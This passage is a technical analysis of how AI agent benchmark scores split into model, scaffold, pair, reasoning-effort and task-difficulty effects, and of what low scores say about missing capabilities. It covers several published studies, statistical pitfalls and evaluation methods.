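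These predictions are good, but they are weak evidence that the abilities are additive. In another test on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger of the two abilities, and then with the smaller. The AUC fell only from 0.939 to 0.937 in both cases. Since the AUC barely changes when a maximum replaces the sum, it would also barely reflect an interaction between model and scaffold, so the test does not support their conclusion that the two don't interact.

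A second check used Terminus 2, a reference scaffold in which Terminal-Bench's creators ran many models. Model abilities estimated from those runs alone correlated at 0.974 with those estimated from all the Terminal-Bench data. But the full data include the Terminus 2 runs, and the average model ran in only about three scaffolds, so the check partly compares the data with themselves.

The estimates of scaffold ability are less reliable than those of model ability. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, and those paired with a strong model tend to get a high estimate. Ge and colleagues also warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialized scaffolds.

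### A separate effect for each pair

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, adds a term for the particular combination of model and scaffold:

log-odds of success = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

The pair effect is what remains of a run's ability after subtracting the model and scaffold effects. Without a further constraint, the equation would be useless, because a large enough pair effect could account for any result.

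Bulut supplies the constraint with random effects. The method treats the models' effects as draws from one bell curve centred on zero, and does the same for scaffolds and for model-scaffold pairs. It first estimates the variance of each curve, which measures how widely the effects spread. It then estimates each individual effect, pulling it towards zero when there is little evidence about it. This pull, called shrinkage, keeps one lucky run from making a rarely tested scaffold look very good.

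Shrinkage also divides credit between a model and its scaffold when the data cannot separate them. Suppose a run's ability is one unit above average, and neither its model nor its scaffold appears in any other run. The method divides that unit in proportion to the variances for models, scaffolds and model-scaffold pairs. Bulut's estimates of these variances for SWE-bench Verified are 1.66, 1.19 and 0.29, so the method assigns 0.53 to the model, 0.38 to the scaffold and 0.09 to the pair. Every isolated run is split in the same proportions, however good its scaffold is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes a similar dependence on assumptions for scaffolds that appear on only one benchmark.

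Labour economists face the same difficulty when they separate the contributions of workers and firms to wages. They can compare firms only through workers who move between them. When few workers move, the estimated effects are noisy, and *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) explains that this noise biases the shares of wage variance attributed to workers and firms. Random effects avoid this bias, but according to *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023), they introduce another by shrinking every effect towards the average.

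### The shares of model, scaffold and pair

Bulut fitted the equation to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, with 83,000 task results, and to 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, most with five attempts per task. The SWE-bench data are poorly connected, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. Bulut therefore also analysed a connected core, in which every model has at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. The table shows the share of the variance in ability attributed to each part, with bootstrap intervals in brackets where Bulut gives them.

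| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model per run | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

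Bulut distrusts the 38% because most of the runs behind it are isolated. The objection is fair, but the core does not show that the true share is much lower. The interval for the core's scaffold share extends to 39%, and the core's models differ far more in ability: their variance is 5.11, compared with 1.66 in the full data. The scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 in the full data to 0.85 in the core. If the core's models had varied as little as those in the full data, its scaffold share would have been about 30%.

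The Terminal-Bench estimates are more reliable because more than half of the models ran in several scaffolds, and the shares hardly change between the full data and the core. On this benchmark, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises a 50% chance of success to 62%, while a model one standard deviation better raises it to 82%.

Bulut also repeated the Terminus 2 check without the overlap, by leaving every Terminus 2 run out when estimating model effects. These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the same 25 models' abilities in Terminus 2. A model's results in other scaffolds are therefore a good guide to its general standing, at least among models as different as these.

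Other comparisons of models and scaffolds also depend on which ones the researchers chose. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects. The models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran only in Terminus 2 and its developer's own scaffold, so the results cannot show, for example, how much Codex would help or hurt a Claude model.

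In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold affected scores more than changing the model. Moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another added 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4), while changing the model within a scaffold made differences of 5.1 and 6.0 points in two comparisons. One of those comparisons was only between HY4 and its smaller version, HY4 Flash.

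### A clear departure that is small on average

To test additivity, Bulut fitted the data with and without the pair effect and compared how probable each fit made the observed results. The test statistic, twice the difference in the logarithms of those probabilities, would exceed 3.84 at most 5% of the time if additivity held. It was 228 on all the SWE-bench runs, 185 in the SWE-bench core and 181 in the Terminal-Bench core, so strict additivity fails on both benchmarks. Leaving out the pair effect also distorts the other estimates, raising the scaffold share in the SWE-bench core from 14% to 19%.

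The result is so clear because each run covers many tasks. With 500 tasks, a SWE-bench run measures ability with a standard error of about 0.14 log-odds. The pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.54, which is nearly four times that error but less than half the models' standard deviation of 1.29. A significance test measures how confidently the data rule out an effect of zero, so with this many tasks it can detect even a modest effect.

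In the Rasch model, a standard error of 0.14 over 500 tasks implies that one unit of ability corresponds to roughly ten percentage points of score. A typical pair effect on SWE-bench Verified is therefore about five points. In standard deviations, the pair effects are about 40% as large as the model effects. Their 9% share of the variance makes them look smaller because variance is measured in squared units.

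Bulut's predictions for unseen pairs give a more practical measure. The table shows their average error, in percentage points of score, on held-out runs. The model and scaffold in each of these runs had both appeared in other runs, but never together on SWE-bench Verified.

| Prediction from | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut's equation | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| The same model's average score | 7.2 | 4.9 |
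| Model average plus scaffold average minus overall average | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| The average of all runs | 19.3 | 18.4 |

On SWE-bench Verified, knowing the scaffold did not improve on predictions from the model's average alone, and on Terminal-Bench it helped by less than a point. Adding the model's and scaffold's averages predicted scores badly, probably because a scaffold run mostly with strong models has a high average, so the sum counts those models' strength twice. Bulut's equation was also off by about 11 points on both benchmarks when only the model or only the scaffold had appeared before.

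In simulated leaderboards with known effects, running a larger share of the possible pairs reduced the prediction error for unseen pairs, while adding tasks helped little. The average error was about 5 points when the pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.3, and 14 to 15 points when the standard deviation was 1.0.

### Do scaffold rankings reverse between models?

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to disagree with Ge and colleagues about much the same SWE-bench submissions. Liu's team looked for cases in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, as in the example of A and B, and calculated the interaction in each. They then repeated the calculation on 100,000 random resamples of the 500 tasks. Six of the nine interactions were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

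In one case, a scaffold from the company EPAM solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. EPAM's scaffold led with both models, so part of this interaction may come from counting tasks instead of using log-odds. In two other cases, the order reversed. EPAM's scaffold beat Agentless and AutoCodeRover with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with GPT-4o it solved 26% of tasks, while the other two solved 38% to 39%. These two interactions were 75.5 and 83 tasks, or 15 and 17 percentage points.

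Such large interactions are compatible with Bulut's small pair variance. Each interaction combines four pair effects, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single pair effect. With pair effects of about five points, the interaction's standard deviation is roughly 11 points, or 55 tasks. Interactions of 44 to 83 tasks are unsurprising on that estimate, especially since they are among the clearest of the nine.

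Pair effects of this size matter little when one model is much stronger than another, but they can easily change the order of close competitors. The top thirty submissions on SWE-bench Verified span only 8.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a spread of 29.8 points that combines scaffold effects, pair effects and differences between submissions.

The evidence for the reversals is weaker than the significance tests suggest. All three interactions described here depend on EPAM's result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an average of three submissions that solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues resampled tasks but not submissions, so their test doesn't account for variation between submissions, a limit they acknowledge. Using only the lowest of the three submissions would eliminate both reversals and shrink the interactions to about 10 and 18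 tasks, while using only the highest would make the interactions larger.

Liu and colleagues also fitted a purely additive formula to 20 combinations of model and scaffold, and it explained 98.9% of the variation in scores. This close fit does not establish that model and scaffold effects simply add together. With ten scaffolds and seven models, the formula has 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores, so it would explain about 79% of the variation even in random data.

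### What the pair effect contains

A scaffold that suits one model produces a pair effect, but so does anything else that distinguishes a run from others with the same labels. Bulut grouped all versions of a scaffold under one name, so an improved version shows up as a pair effect. Choosing the best of several attempts at each task can also produce one, as can luck.

These other causes could account for much of the pair share on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues found five combinations of model and scaffold with repeated submissions, whose scores differed by a median of 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points. If Bulut's pair effect consisted entirely of version changes and luck, two submissions of the same combination would typically differ by about that much. Five combinations are too few to be conclusive, but Bulut's predictions also suggest that these causes matter. For repeated submissions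 of a known pair, the 95% intervals contained the measured ability only 58% of the time.

Damaged data can inflate the pair effect much further. Bulut found two SWE-bench runs whose task results contradicted their reported scores. The Gemini 3 Pro run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet run had a reported score of 52.8%, but its file marked 89.8% of tasks as unsolved. Including these two runs raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. With the other variances unchanged, the pair share would have risen from 9% to 37%. Only 41 of the original 168 runs came with a reported score, so Bulut could not check the rest for the same problem.

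In self-submitted results, teams choose their models and scaffolds together, a further problem that no choice of formula can correct. A team with skilled engineers may spend months adapting its scaffold to the newest model, and the estimated scaffold effect then includes the engineers' work. Another developer who uses that scaffold with a different model may not get the estimated gain. Bulut and Liu and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects.

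### Experiments that run every combination

Researchers who run every model in every scaffold themselves avoid the teams' choices, and repeated runs let them separate fit from luck. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They divided the variation in average scores into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect + run-to-run variation

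Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the particular combination of model and scaffold for 12%, and run-to-run variation for 18%. Averaging three runs doesn't remove all the run-to-run variation, and what remains would by itself add about 6 percentage points to the combination's share. About half of that 12% therefore probably reflects how well particular models and scaffolds work together. These shares are not directly comparable with Bulut's because they describe percentage scores and a narrower group of models.

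A controlled experiment can also produce a reversal. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran several models in four scaffolds, with four runs per task. The table shows results for two of the models on SWE-bench-45, which has 45 coding tasks, and LOCA-Bench, which has 75 long planning tasks.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 | Codex | 36.1% | 30.6% |
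| SWE-bench-45 | OpenCode | 32.2% | 62.8% |
| LOCA-Bench | Codex | 50.7% | 87.0% |
| LOCA-Bench | OpenCode | 31.0% | 21.0% |

DeepSeek's 5.6-point lead on the coding tasks in Codex could be chance, since there are only 45 of those tasks. The changes in MiniMax's scores are much too large to be chance. Moving it from Codex to OpenCode raised its score by 32 points on the coding tasks and lowered it by 66 points on the planning tasks.

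How well a scaffold suits a model can depend on the kind of task. OpenCode helped MiniMax 36 points more than it helped DeepSeek on the coding tasks, but 46 points less on the planning tasks. This interaction averages −5 points across the two benchmarks, so fitting a single effect for each model-scaffold pair to both would hide most of it.

*Harness or Model?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on private coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each ran in its developer's scaffold and in a neutral one. The benefit of the developer's scaffold did not differ detectably between the two companies (interaction 0.12 log-odds, standard error 0.23). But Opus 4.8 did better in its developer's scaffold on one kind of work and in the neutral scaffold on another, and the advantage of the developer's scaffold differed by 32.7 points between the two kinds (95% interval 9.7 to 56.7).

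## How do difficulty, effort and scaffold act together, and what does an average hide?

Bulut's equation gives each model, scaffold and pair one effect that is the same on every task, and it has no term for reasoning effort. But effort changed GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score far more in the standard setup than in the adapted one, and the choice of scaffold mattered to Claude Opus 4.7 mainly on GAIA's harder questions. An equation that allows for difficulty and effort needs more terms:

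log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair + β × effort − difficulty + γ × effort × difficulty + δ × difficulty

Here effort is the number of steps above the lowest setting, and difficulty is zero for an average task. Each scaffold has its own δ.

| Term | Meaning of a positive value | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| model | the model does better than average | several models in the same scaffold |
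| scaffold | the scaffold raises success for models in general | several scaffolds running the same models |
| pair | the model does better in this scaffold than the two separate effects predict | two or more models crossed with two or more scaffolds, with repeated runs |
| β | more effort raises success on an average task | the same agent at two or more effort levels |
| difficulty | the task is harder than average | results from several agents, or human times |
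| γ | effort helps more on harder tasks | easy and hard tasks at two or more effort levels |
| δ | the scaffold helps more on harder tasks | easy and hard tasks in two or more scaffolds |

Suppose the model effect is 1.0, the scaffold effect 0.3, the pair effect −0.2, β 0.4, γ 0.1 and δ −0.2. On a task of difficulty 1.5, with effort two steps above the lowest, the log-odds of success are 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, a 60% chance. At the lowest effort, the chance is 33%. On an easy task of difficulty −1.5, the same increase in effort raises the chance only from 95% to 97%.

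The equation still simplifies by using the same β for every model and scaffold, although DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained much less from effort in Claude Code than in DeepSeek's own scaffold. It also cannot represent a model that does better with reasoning off than at low effort. Analysts can add terms for these cases, but the data become expensive to collect. Crossing five models, four scaffolds, four effort levels and 100 tasks, with three runs of each combination, would take 24,000 runs, more than the 21,730 in the whole HAL study.

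We can learn almost nothing about γ and δ from tasks that an agent always solves or always fails. Liu and colleagues, who had models build industrial software from written specifications, ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two tasks and got the same score at every level. On one task, that score was initially 29 operations out of 31, but the two misses were due to faults in the grader. After the repair, every level scored 31, which left no room for improvement, yet xhigh effort cost nearly twice as much as high.

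Difficulty estimates should also come from runs other than the ones being compared. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task at both low and high effort, and an evaluator calls a task hard if the low-effort run fails. The agent will solve half of these "hard" tasks at high effort by luck, so higher effort will seem to raise success on them from 0% to 50%. It will also seem to lower success on the "easy" tasks from 100% to 50%.

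*Anchor* (2026) avoids this problem by generating tasks with adjustable difficulty for ERP-Bench, a test of business-management software. Harder settings lowered success for every model in every scaffold. Which model did better also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 led Claude in a coding scaffold but trailed it in both scaffolds that operate a graphical interface.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

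A token budget doesn't fit into the sum, because it stops some runs and leaves the others unaffected. It enters as a multiplier:

chance of success within the budget = p × F

Here p, from the equation above, is the chance of success without a token limit, and F is the share of those successes that would finish within the limit. Suppose more effort raises p from 70% to 80% but makes runs longer, so that F falls from 50% to 40%. The recorded success rate then falls from 35% to 32%. An analyst who ignored the limit would estimate a negative β, even though more effort made the agent better at the task. To estimate F, evaluators need to know how many tokens each success took and which runs hit the limit.

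*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company-scale data work, may contain a real case of high reasoning effort lowering a model's score. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 21.1 at low effort, 26.3 at medium and 24.4 at high. It also accounted for all 65 runs that exhausted the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Longer reasoning fills that window sooner, which may explain the drop at high effort.

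Evaluators sometimes raise a limit along with effort to prevent this. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), which tests a scaffold for questions about images, allowed most methods 16,000 output tokens per call, but 64,000 at max effort. If the lower limit was already cutting off some responses at xhigh, any gain from xhigh to max would come partly from the higher limit.

Repeated attempts enter the equation as a count of successes. If the n attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, this count follows a binomial distribution with chance p. Fitting the equation to single attempts and calculating pass@k afterwards is better, because the size of an effect changes with k. An improvement of one log-odds unit raises the chance of success on a single attempt from 5% to 12.5%, but it raises pass@10 from 40% to 74%, which is 1.4 log-odds units.

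### How far published fits go

No published study appears to fit all of these terms jointly. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework and software package from AISI, gives the clearest treatment of effort and difficulty together. It uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which shrink poorly measured effects much as Bulut's random effects do.

In their agent example, Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with about ten runs per task in each setting and 11,650 results in total. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini ran at several effort levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview ran only without reasoning. The equation was:

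log-odds of success = model + difficulty level + γ × effort + task

In this equation, γ is the whole effect of one step of effort, with a separate value for each model at each of GAIA's three difficulty levels. This is more flexible than a single β and γ for all models, but the equation has no scaffold term.

On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A binomial distribution with a smoothly varying chance of success fits such data badly, so the researchers let each combination of model, task and effort have its own chance θ:

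θ ~ Beta(φp, φ(1 − p))

The average of θ is the p from the equation, and a small φ pushes individual values of θ towards 0% and 100%. With p = 50% and φ = 1, the number of successes in ten attempts has a standard deviation of 3.7, compared with 1.6 for a binomial. Ten attempts at one task then give only about as much information on p as one attempt at each of two tasks. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek added the same kind of extra variation to a Rasch model, which markedly improved the fit on a mathematics contest and on the agent benchmark Toolathlon.

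Effort raised o3-mini's success at all three difficulty levels, and o1's on easy and medium tasks. For o1 on hard tasks, the interval for γ included zero, and Luettgau and colleagues concluded that effort was not effective there. That conclusion is too strong, because GAIA has only 26 hard tasks and an interval that includes zero can also include a useful gain. The near-zero estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview are uninformative. Neither model's effort varied, so the estimates reflect the prior, which is centred on zero.

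The version with effort and the beta-binomial also scored better than a version with neither on WAIC, which estimates how well a fit will predict new data. Because the versions differ in both respects, this result does not by itself show that effort matters. The positive values of γ are better evidence.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later tested how such estimates change when data are scarce. Effort estimates from hierarchical models were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. This stability is useful when runs are expensive, but a prior that pulls estimates towards a fixed value would also stabilise them without making them more accurate.

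The table shows which effects the main published fits include. All of them also have a term for the difficulty of tasks.

| Study | Model | Scaffold and pair | Effort | What varies with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | yes | no | yes | effect of effort |
| Starace | yes | yes | reasoning off | nothing |
| Bulut | yes | yes | no | nothing |
| McFadyen and colleagues | by release date | one scaffold | fixed at high | effect of release date |
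| *Agent Evaluation Reliability* | yes | yes | merged with model | effects of model and scaffold |

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* comes closest to the full equation. It uses HAL's results to fit effects for models, scaffolds, tasks and every pairing of the three. But it treats GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as separate models, so it does not estimate a general effect of effort. Each benchmark also has only two or three scaffolds, and there are too few repeated runs to separate a three-way interaction of task, model and scaffold from luck.

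Other studies also do not separate luck from interactions. *DeltaScience* attributes 31.8% of the variation in its scores to a combination of task-agent interactions and everything left unexplained. It interprets the size of this share as a sign of "genuine specialization", but some of it must be ordinary variation between runs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) crossed three models with three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The separate effects of task, model and scaffold explain only 35% of the variation between success and failure, and the rest again mixes interactions with luck.

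Leaving an interaction out of a model can produce a coefficient that is wrong for every case it covers. Starace's logistic fit estimates that the planner-actor-rater scaffold adds the same 1.20 to Opus 4.7's log-odds, compared with ReAct, at both levels of GAIA. The average scores suggest a gain of about 1.4 at Level 2 and none at Level 1. Starace notes that Level 2 dominates the fit because it has more results and larger gaps.

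DeepSeek's runs and *OpenVLHarness* provide better data on effort and scaffold together. *OpenVLHarness* ran GPT-6 Luna with four methods at five effort levels on 22 benchmarks, producing 524,580 answers. Either dataset could support a fit that includes effort, scaffold and difficulty, but only for one model, and *OpenVLHarness* has only one run per combination.

### An interaction can depend on the scale

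Suppose a new setting adds one log-odds unit on every task. It raises a 5% chance of success to 12.5%, a 50% chance to 73%, and a 95% chance to 98%, which are gains of 7.5, 23 and 3 percentage points. The setting therefore helps medium tasks most in percentage points, even though the equation contains no interaction between the setting and task difficulty.

Conversely, a setting that adds ten percentage points everywhere raises success rates from 5% to 15%, 50% to 60% and 85% to 95%. In log-odds, these gains are 1.2, 0.4 and 1.2, so the setting seems to help medium tasks least. When a setting has an effect and tasks differ in difficulty, a constant gain on one scale usually implies an interaction on the other.

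The choice of scale also affects McFadyen and colleagues' equation for the tasks that newer models unlock, because they fitted it to probabilities instead of log-odds. Their equation predicts gains of 44 points on harder Terminal-Bench tasks and 17 points on easier ones. A constant gain of two log-odds units would produce a similar pattern, raising a 27% chance of success by 46 points and an 88% chance by 10.

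Log-odds also have a weakness near 0% and 100%, where they magnify tiny differences in score. In ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra, the adapted setup's advantage was greatest at low effort when measured in percentage points (80.5), but greatest at high effort when measured in log-odds (6.7 units, compared with 5.4 at low effort). This is mainly because Astra scored 99.9% in the adapted setup at high effort, and the step from 98.4% to 99.9% alone is worth 2.8 units. With one run per setting, that step could easily be luck.

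Some interactions remain whether they are measured in percentage points or log-odds. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex and in a simpler scaffold that calls the model directly. The simpler scaffold led by 75.6% to 67.6% at medium effort and by 81.6% to 79.6% at high effort. Its lead shrank from 8 points to 2, and from 0.40 to 0.13 in log-odds, so the 100% ceiling does not explain the change. Chance might explain it, since with independent samples a change this large would be statistically significant only at about 1,200 runs in each of the four conditions.

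The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit a customer who wants to know how many more tasks an agent will complete. An analyst predicting results in untested conditions should use the scale on which effects stay most nearly constant. That is often log-odds, but it has to be checked against data. Bulut's predictions were better in log-odds, but this is only weak evidence for that scale because the percentage rule probably double counts.

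### When the mix of tasks decides the ranking

Suppose agent A solves 95% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while agent B solves 85% and 30%. The table shows their average scores on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 78% | 74% |
| 40% easy, 60% hard | 44% | 52% |

A leads by four points on the first benchmark and B leads by eight on the second, although neither agent has changed. A ranks first whenever more than two thirds of the tasks are easy. The agents rank in a different order on easy and hard tasks, so agent and difficulty interact on any scale of measurement, and no single ability score can describe the pattern.

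The mix of tasks in a benchmark often depends on how many of each kind its designers could collect. In another example from *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all questions is 78%, but the average of the two subjects' scores is 65.5%. Luettgau and colleagues prefer an overall estimate midway between the two scores and regard the average over all questions as an overestimate. Weighting the subjects equally is a sensible default, but the 78% is more useful to someone with mostly reasoning questions.

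An average gain can also hide a group of tasks on which little or nothing improved. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 27B on 800 planning problems, first with a direct prompt and then in the OpenCode scaffold, where it could keep notes in files. The scaffold raised the overall score by 5.9 points. But in OpenCode the model still solved only 1% of the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 96.5% of the easiest quarter. The hardest quarter therefore gained at most one point, while the other three gained at least 7.5 points on average.

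### Pooling runs with different settings

An uneven mix of settings can make an average misleading, just as an uneven mix of tasks can. Suppose model A scores 70% at high effort and 40% at low effort, while model B scores 75% and 45%. If 90% of A's runs used high effort and 90% of B's used low effort, A's pooled score would be 67% and B's would be 48%, putting the better model 19 points behind.

Simply averaging the GAIA runs in *HiBayES* would produce this error, since o1's results come from several effort levels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's come only from runs without reasoning. Analysts can correct for such imbalances by using an equation that includes effort or by comparing the models at matched settings.

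Matching tasks across settings also helps, but it limits which comparisons are fair. *Argo-Bench* compares a model's effort levels using only the tasks that the model completed at every level. This makes one model's levels comparable with each other, but scores for different models are less comparable because each model may have completed different tasks.

Pooling can also make scores look more repeatable than they are. Researchers often measure repeatability as the share of variation that comes from lasting differences rather than luck. If they pool raw scores from easy and hard tasks, the differences between tasks count as lasting differences between agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) therefore subtracts each task's average before pooling. Without this step, its pooled repeatability would have been higher than that of any single task.

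### Reporting the best of many configurations

Developers often try many prompts, scaffolds and effort levels and report the best score. Suppose they test 20 configurations that all have a true success rate of 60%, each on a separate set of 100 tasks, so that each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average. A fresh test of the winning configuration would give about 60% on average.

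Chance also inflates the gap between the best and worst configurations. Starace measured each model's sensitivity to scaffolds as the highest of three scores minus the lowest. If three equally good scaffolds had scores with independent standard errors of 3 points, this gap would still average about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gap at Level 2 was 5.8 points, which Starace treats as borderline evidence of a scaffold effect because the interval narrowly excludes zero. But this gap can never be negative, so chance alone would also produce an interval just above zero.

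Gains found by searching for a better scaffold often shrink on a fresh test. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had language models rewrite scaffolds to raise another model's score, then tested all 180 final scaffolds on models not used in the search. On three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, every scaffold kept only part of its gain. The lost gain was probably part luck and part real fit to the original model, but the test does not separate the two. The ranking of the models that wrote the scaffolds was more stable, and all seven pairs with a clear winner kept the same winner.

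In *cua-speedrun*, a coding agent tried 34 methods for selecting a set of 32 tasks and saw only each method's errors on validation data. The improvements it found on that data did not carry over to a model held out of the search.

More data would not remove the problem if the configurations really differ. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) scored models on 3,679 non-agent questions in 26 configurations that varied details such as the format of the answer options. Four different models came first in at least one configuration. Gemma 4 31B won 16 of them, by a median of 181.5 questions, and Qwen3 14B won eight, by a median of 98.5. These margins are too large to be ties broken by luck. An evaluator who tried all 26 configurations and published one could therefore choose the winner while reporting only accurate scores.

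### Equal totals, different tasks

Two agents that each solve 70 of 100 tasks may solve the same 70, or they may have only 40 in common and solve all 100 between them. The totals are equal in both cases, but in the second a company could solve 30 more tasks by using both agents than by using either alone, provided it could tell which answer to accept.

A change in the total number of tasks solved is the number gained minus the number lost, so a small change can hide many gains and losses, as Sun and colleagues found when they varied effort. Chance alone can also change which tasks an agent solves. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two runs would have about 49 solved tasks in common and solve about 91 between them.

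Evaluators therefore need to compare the differences between two agents' results with the differences between repeated runs of one agent. When Liu and Han did this, switching scaffolds changed no more outcomes than rerunning the same agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports that the choice of scaffold can change which tasks a model solves even when the total does not improve. The findings may disagree because HAL's scaffolds differ more from one another than the three coding scaffolds Liu and Han compared.

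### When the average is the right answer

If a company knows its mix of tasks and will use an agent exactly as tested, it can multiply the average success rate for that mix by the number of tasks to get the expected number of successes. This works however difficulty, effort and scaffold interact, and it requires no difficulty estimates and no choice between points and log-odds. If 80% of the company's tasks are easy, agent A from the earlier example will complete more tasks overall than agent B.

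If the company values some tasks more than others, it can account for this by weighting the average. If 80% of tasks are still easy, B becomes the better choice once a hard task is worth more than twice as much as an easy one.

Averages also rank complete agents reliably. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates the share of score variation that reflects differences that would persist on new tasks of the same kind. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, the estimated share ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across benchmarks. It was lower for the underlying models, from 0.148 to 0.841, because a ranking of models also has to hold in untested scaffolds.

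## When does a low score show that a capability is missing?

An average score predicts how an agent will perform under the conditions of the test. A claim that a model cannot write a working exploit, or that "AI" cannot diagnose a rare disease, also covers scaffolds, budgets and effort levels that nobody tested.

A single genuine success refutes the claim that a model lacks a capability, and later failures change only the estimate of how often the model succeeds. A failure may come from the setup, so scores are lower bounds on underlying capability. Starace notes that METR treats its published time horizons this way.

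The weight of a failure depends on e, the chance that the test would have produced a success if the model had the ability. Let π be the evaluator's initial probability that the model has it. If a model without the ability never passes, the probability after a failed test is:

P(ability | failure) = π(1 − e) / (π(1 − e) + 1 − π)

If π is 50%, a failure lowers the probability to 9% when e is 90%, to 33% when e is 50%, and to 47% when e is 10%, which is almost no change.

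Repeating a test makes it less likely that a low score is due to chance, but it doesn't correct a flawed setup. Twenty failures in 20 runs rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance of success above 14% per run in that setup, and 300 failures in 300 runs rule out a chance above 1%. However, if the scaffold discards a fact that the task requires, 300 failures provide no more evidence about the model than one does. Trying a different scaffold or a larger budget would be more informative than repeating the same test.

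Evaluators who want to save runs risk stopping too early, because a string of failures can make an estimate look precise before it is. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes AISI software that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. On a 200-task example with ten planned runs per task, it cut 57% to 97% of the runs in nine test settings without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously as scores approach zero, where a rare success matters most.

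### Sorting failures by cause

A 2024 method for safety evaluations tries to estimate what a model could do with moderate extra work, without evaluators having to do all of that work. Evaluators first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best scaffold they have, and improve the agent on a set of development tasks. They then run it on separate test tasks, read the failed runs and sort them into three groups.

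| Failure | Examples | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | cut-off instructions, a refusal, a crash, unchecked work submitted with budget to spare | repair and rerun, or count as a success |
| Real | wrong reasoning about a difficult concept, losing track of earlier information | leave as a failure |
| Trade-off | checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out | either of the above |

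A spurious failure has a fix that works on nearly all tasks, and an attentive person without special expertise could spot it. For example, when METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, the agent often stopped to offer to do more work, although no user was there to reply. One line in the prompt might prevent this. A trade-off failure has an easy fix on one task that would cause problems on others. For example, less checking would help an over-careful agent finish a task, but it would let more mistakes through on other tasks.

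Real failures and trade-offs count as evidence that a capability is missing only if the evaluators first seriously tried to remove them on the development tasks. The evaluators can stop once they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the five largest if new ones keep appearing.

Counting spurious failures as successes can overstate the score. Suppose 100 runs produce 50 successes, 20 spurious failures and 30 real ones. The raw score is 50%, and counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 70%. If those 20 runs would have succeeded as often as the other 80, the true figure is 62.5%. A safety evaluator can reasonably use 70% as an upper estimate, but a customer should ask for the results of rerunning those 20.

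The boundaries between the groups are based on evaluators' experience, and nobody had tested them experimentally when the method appeared. One possible check is to look for frequent failures on easy tasks, which suggest poor elicitation because success should fall smoothly as tasks get harder. Another is to have a second team try to beat the first team's score.

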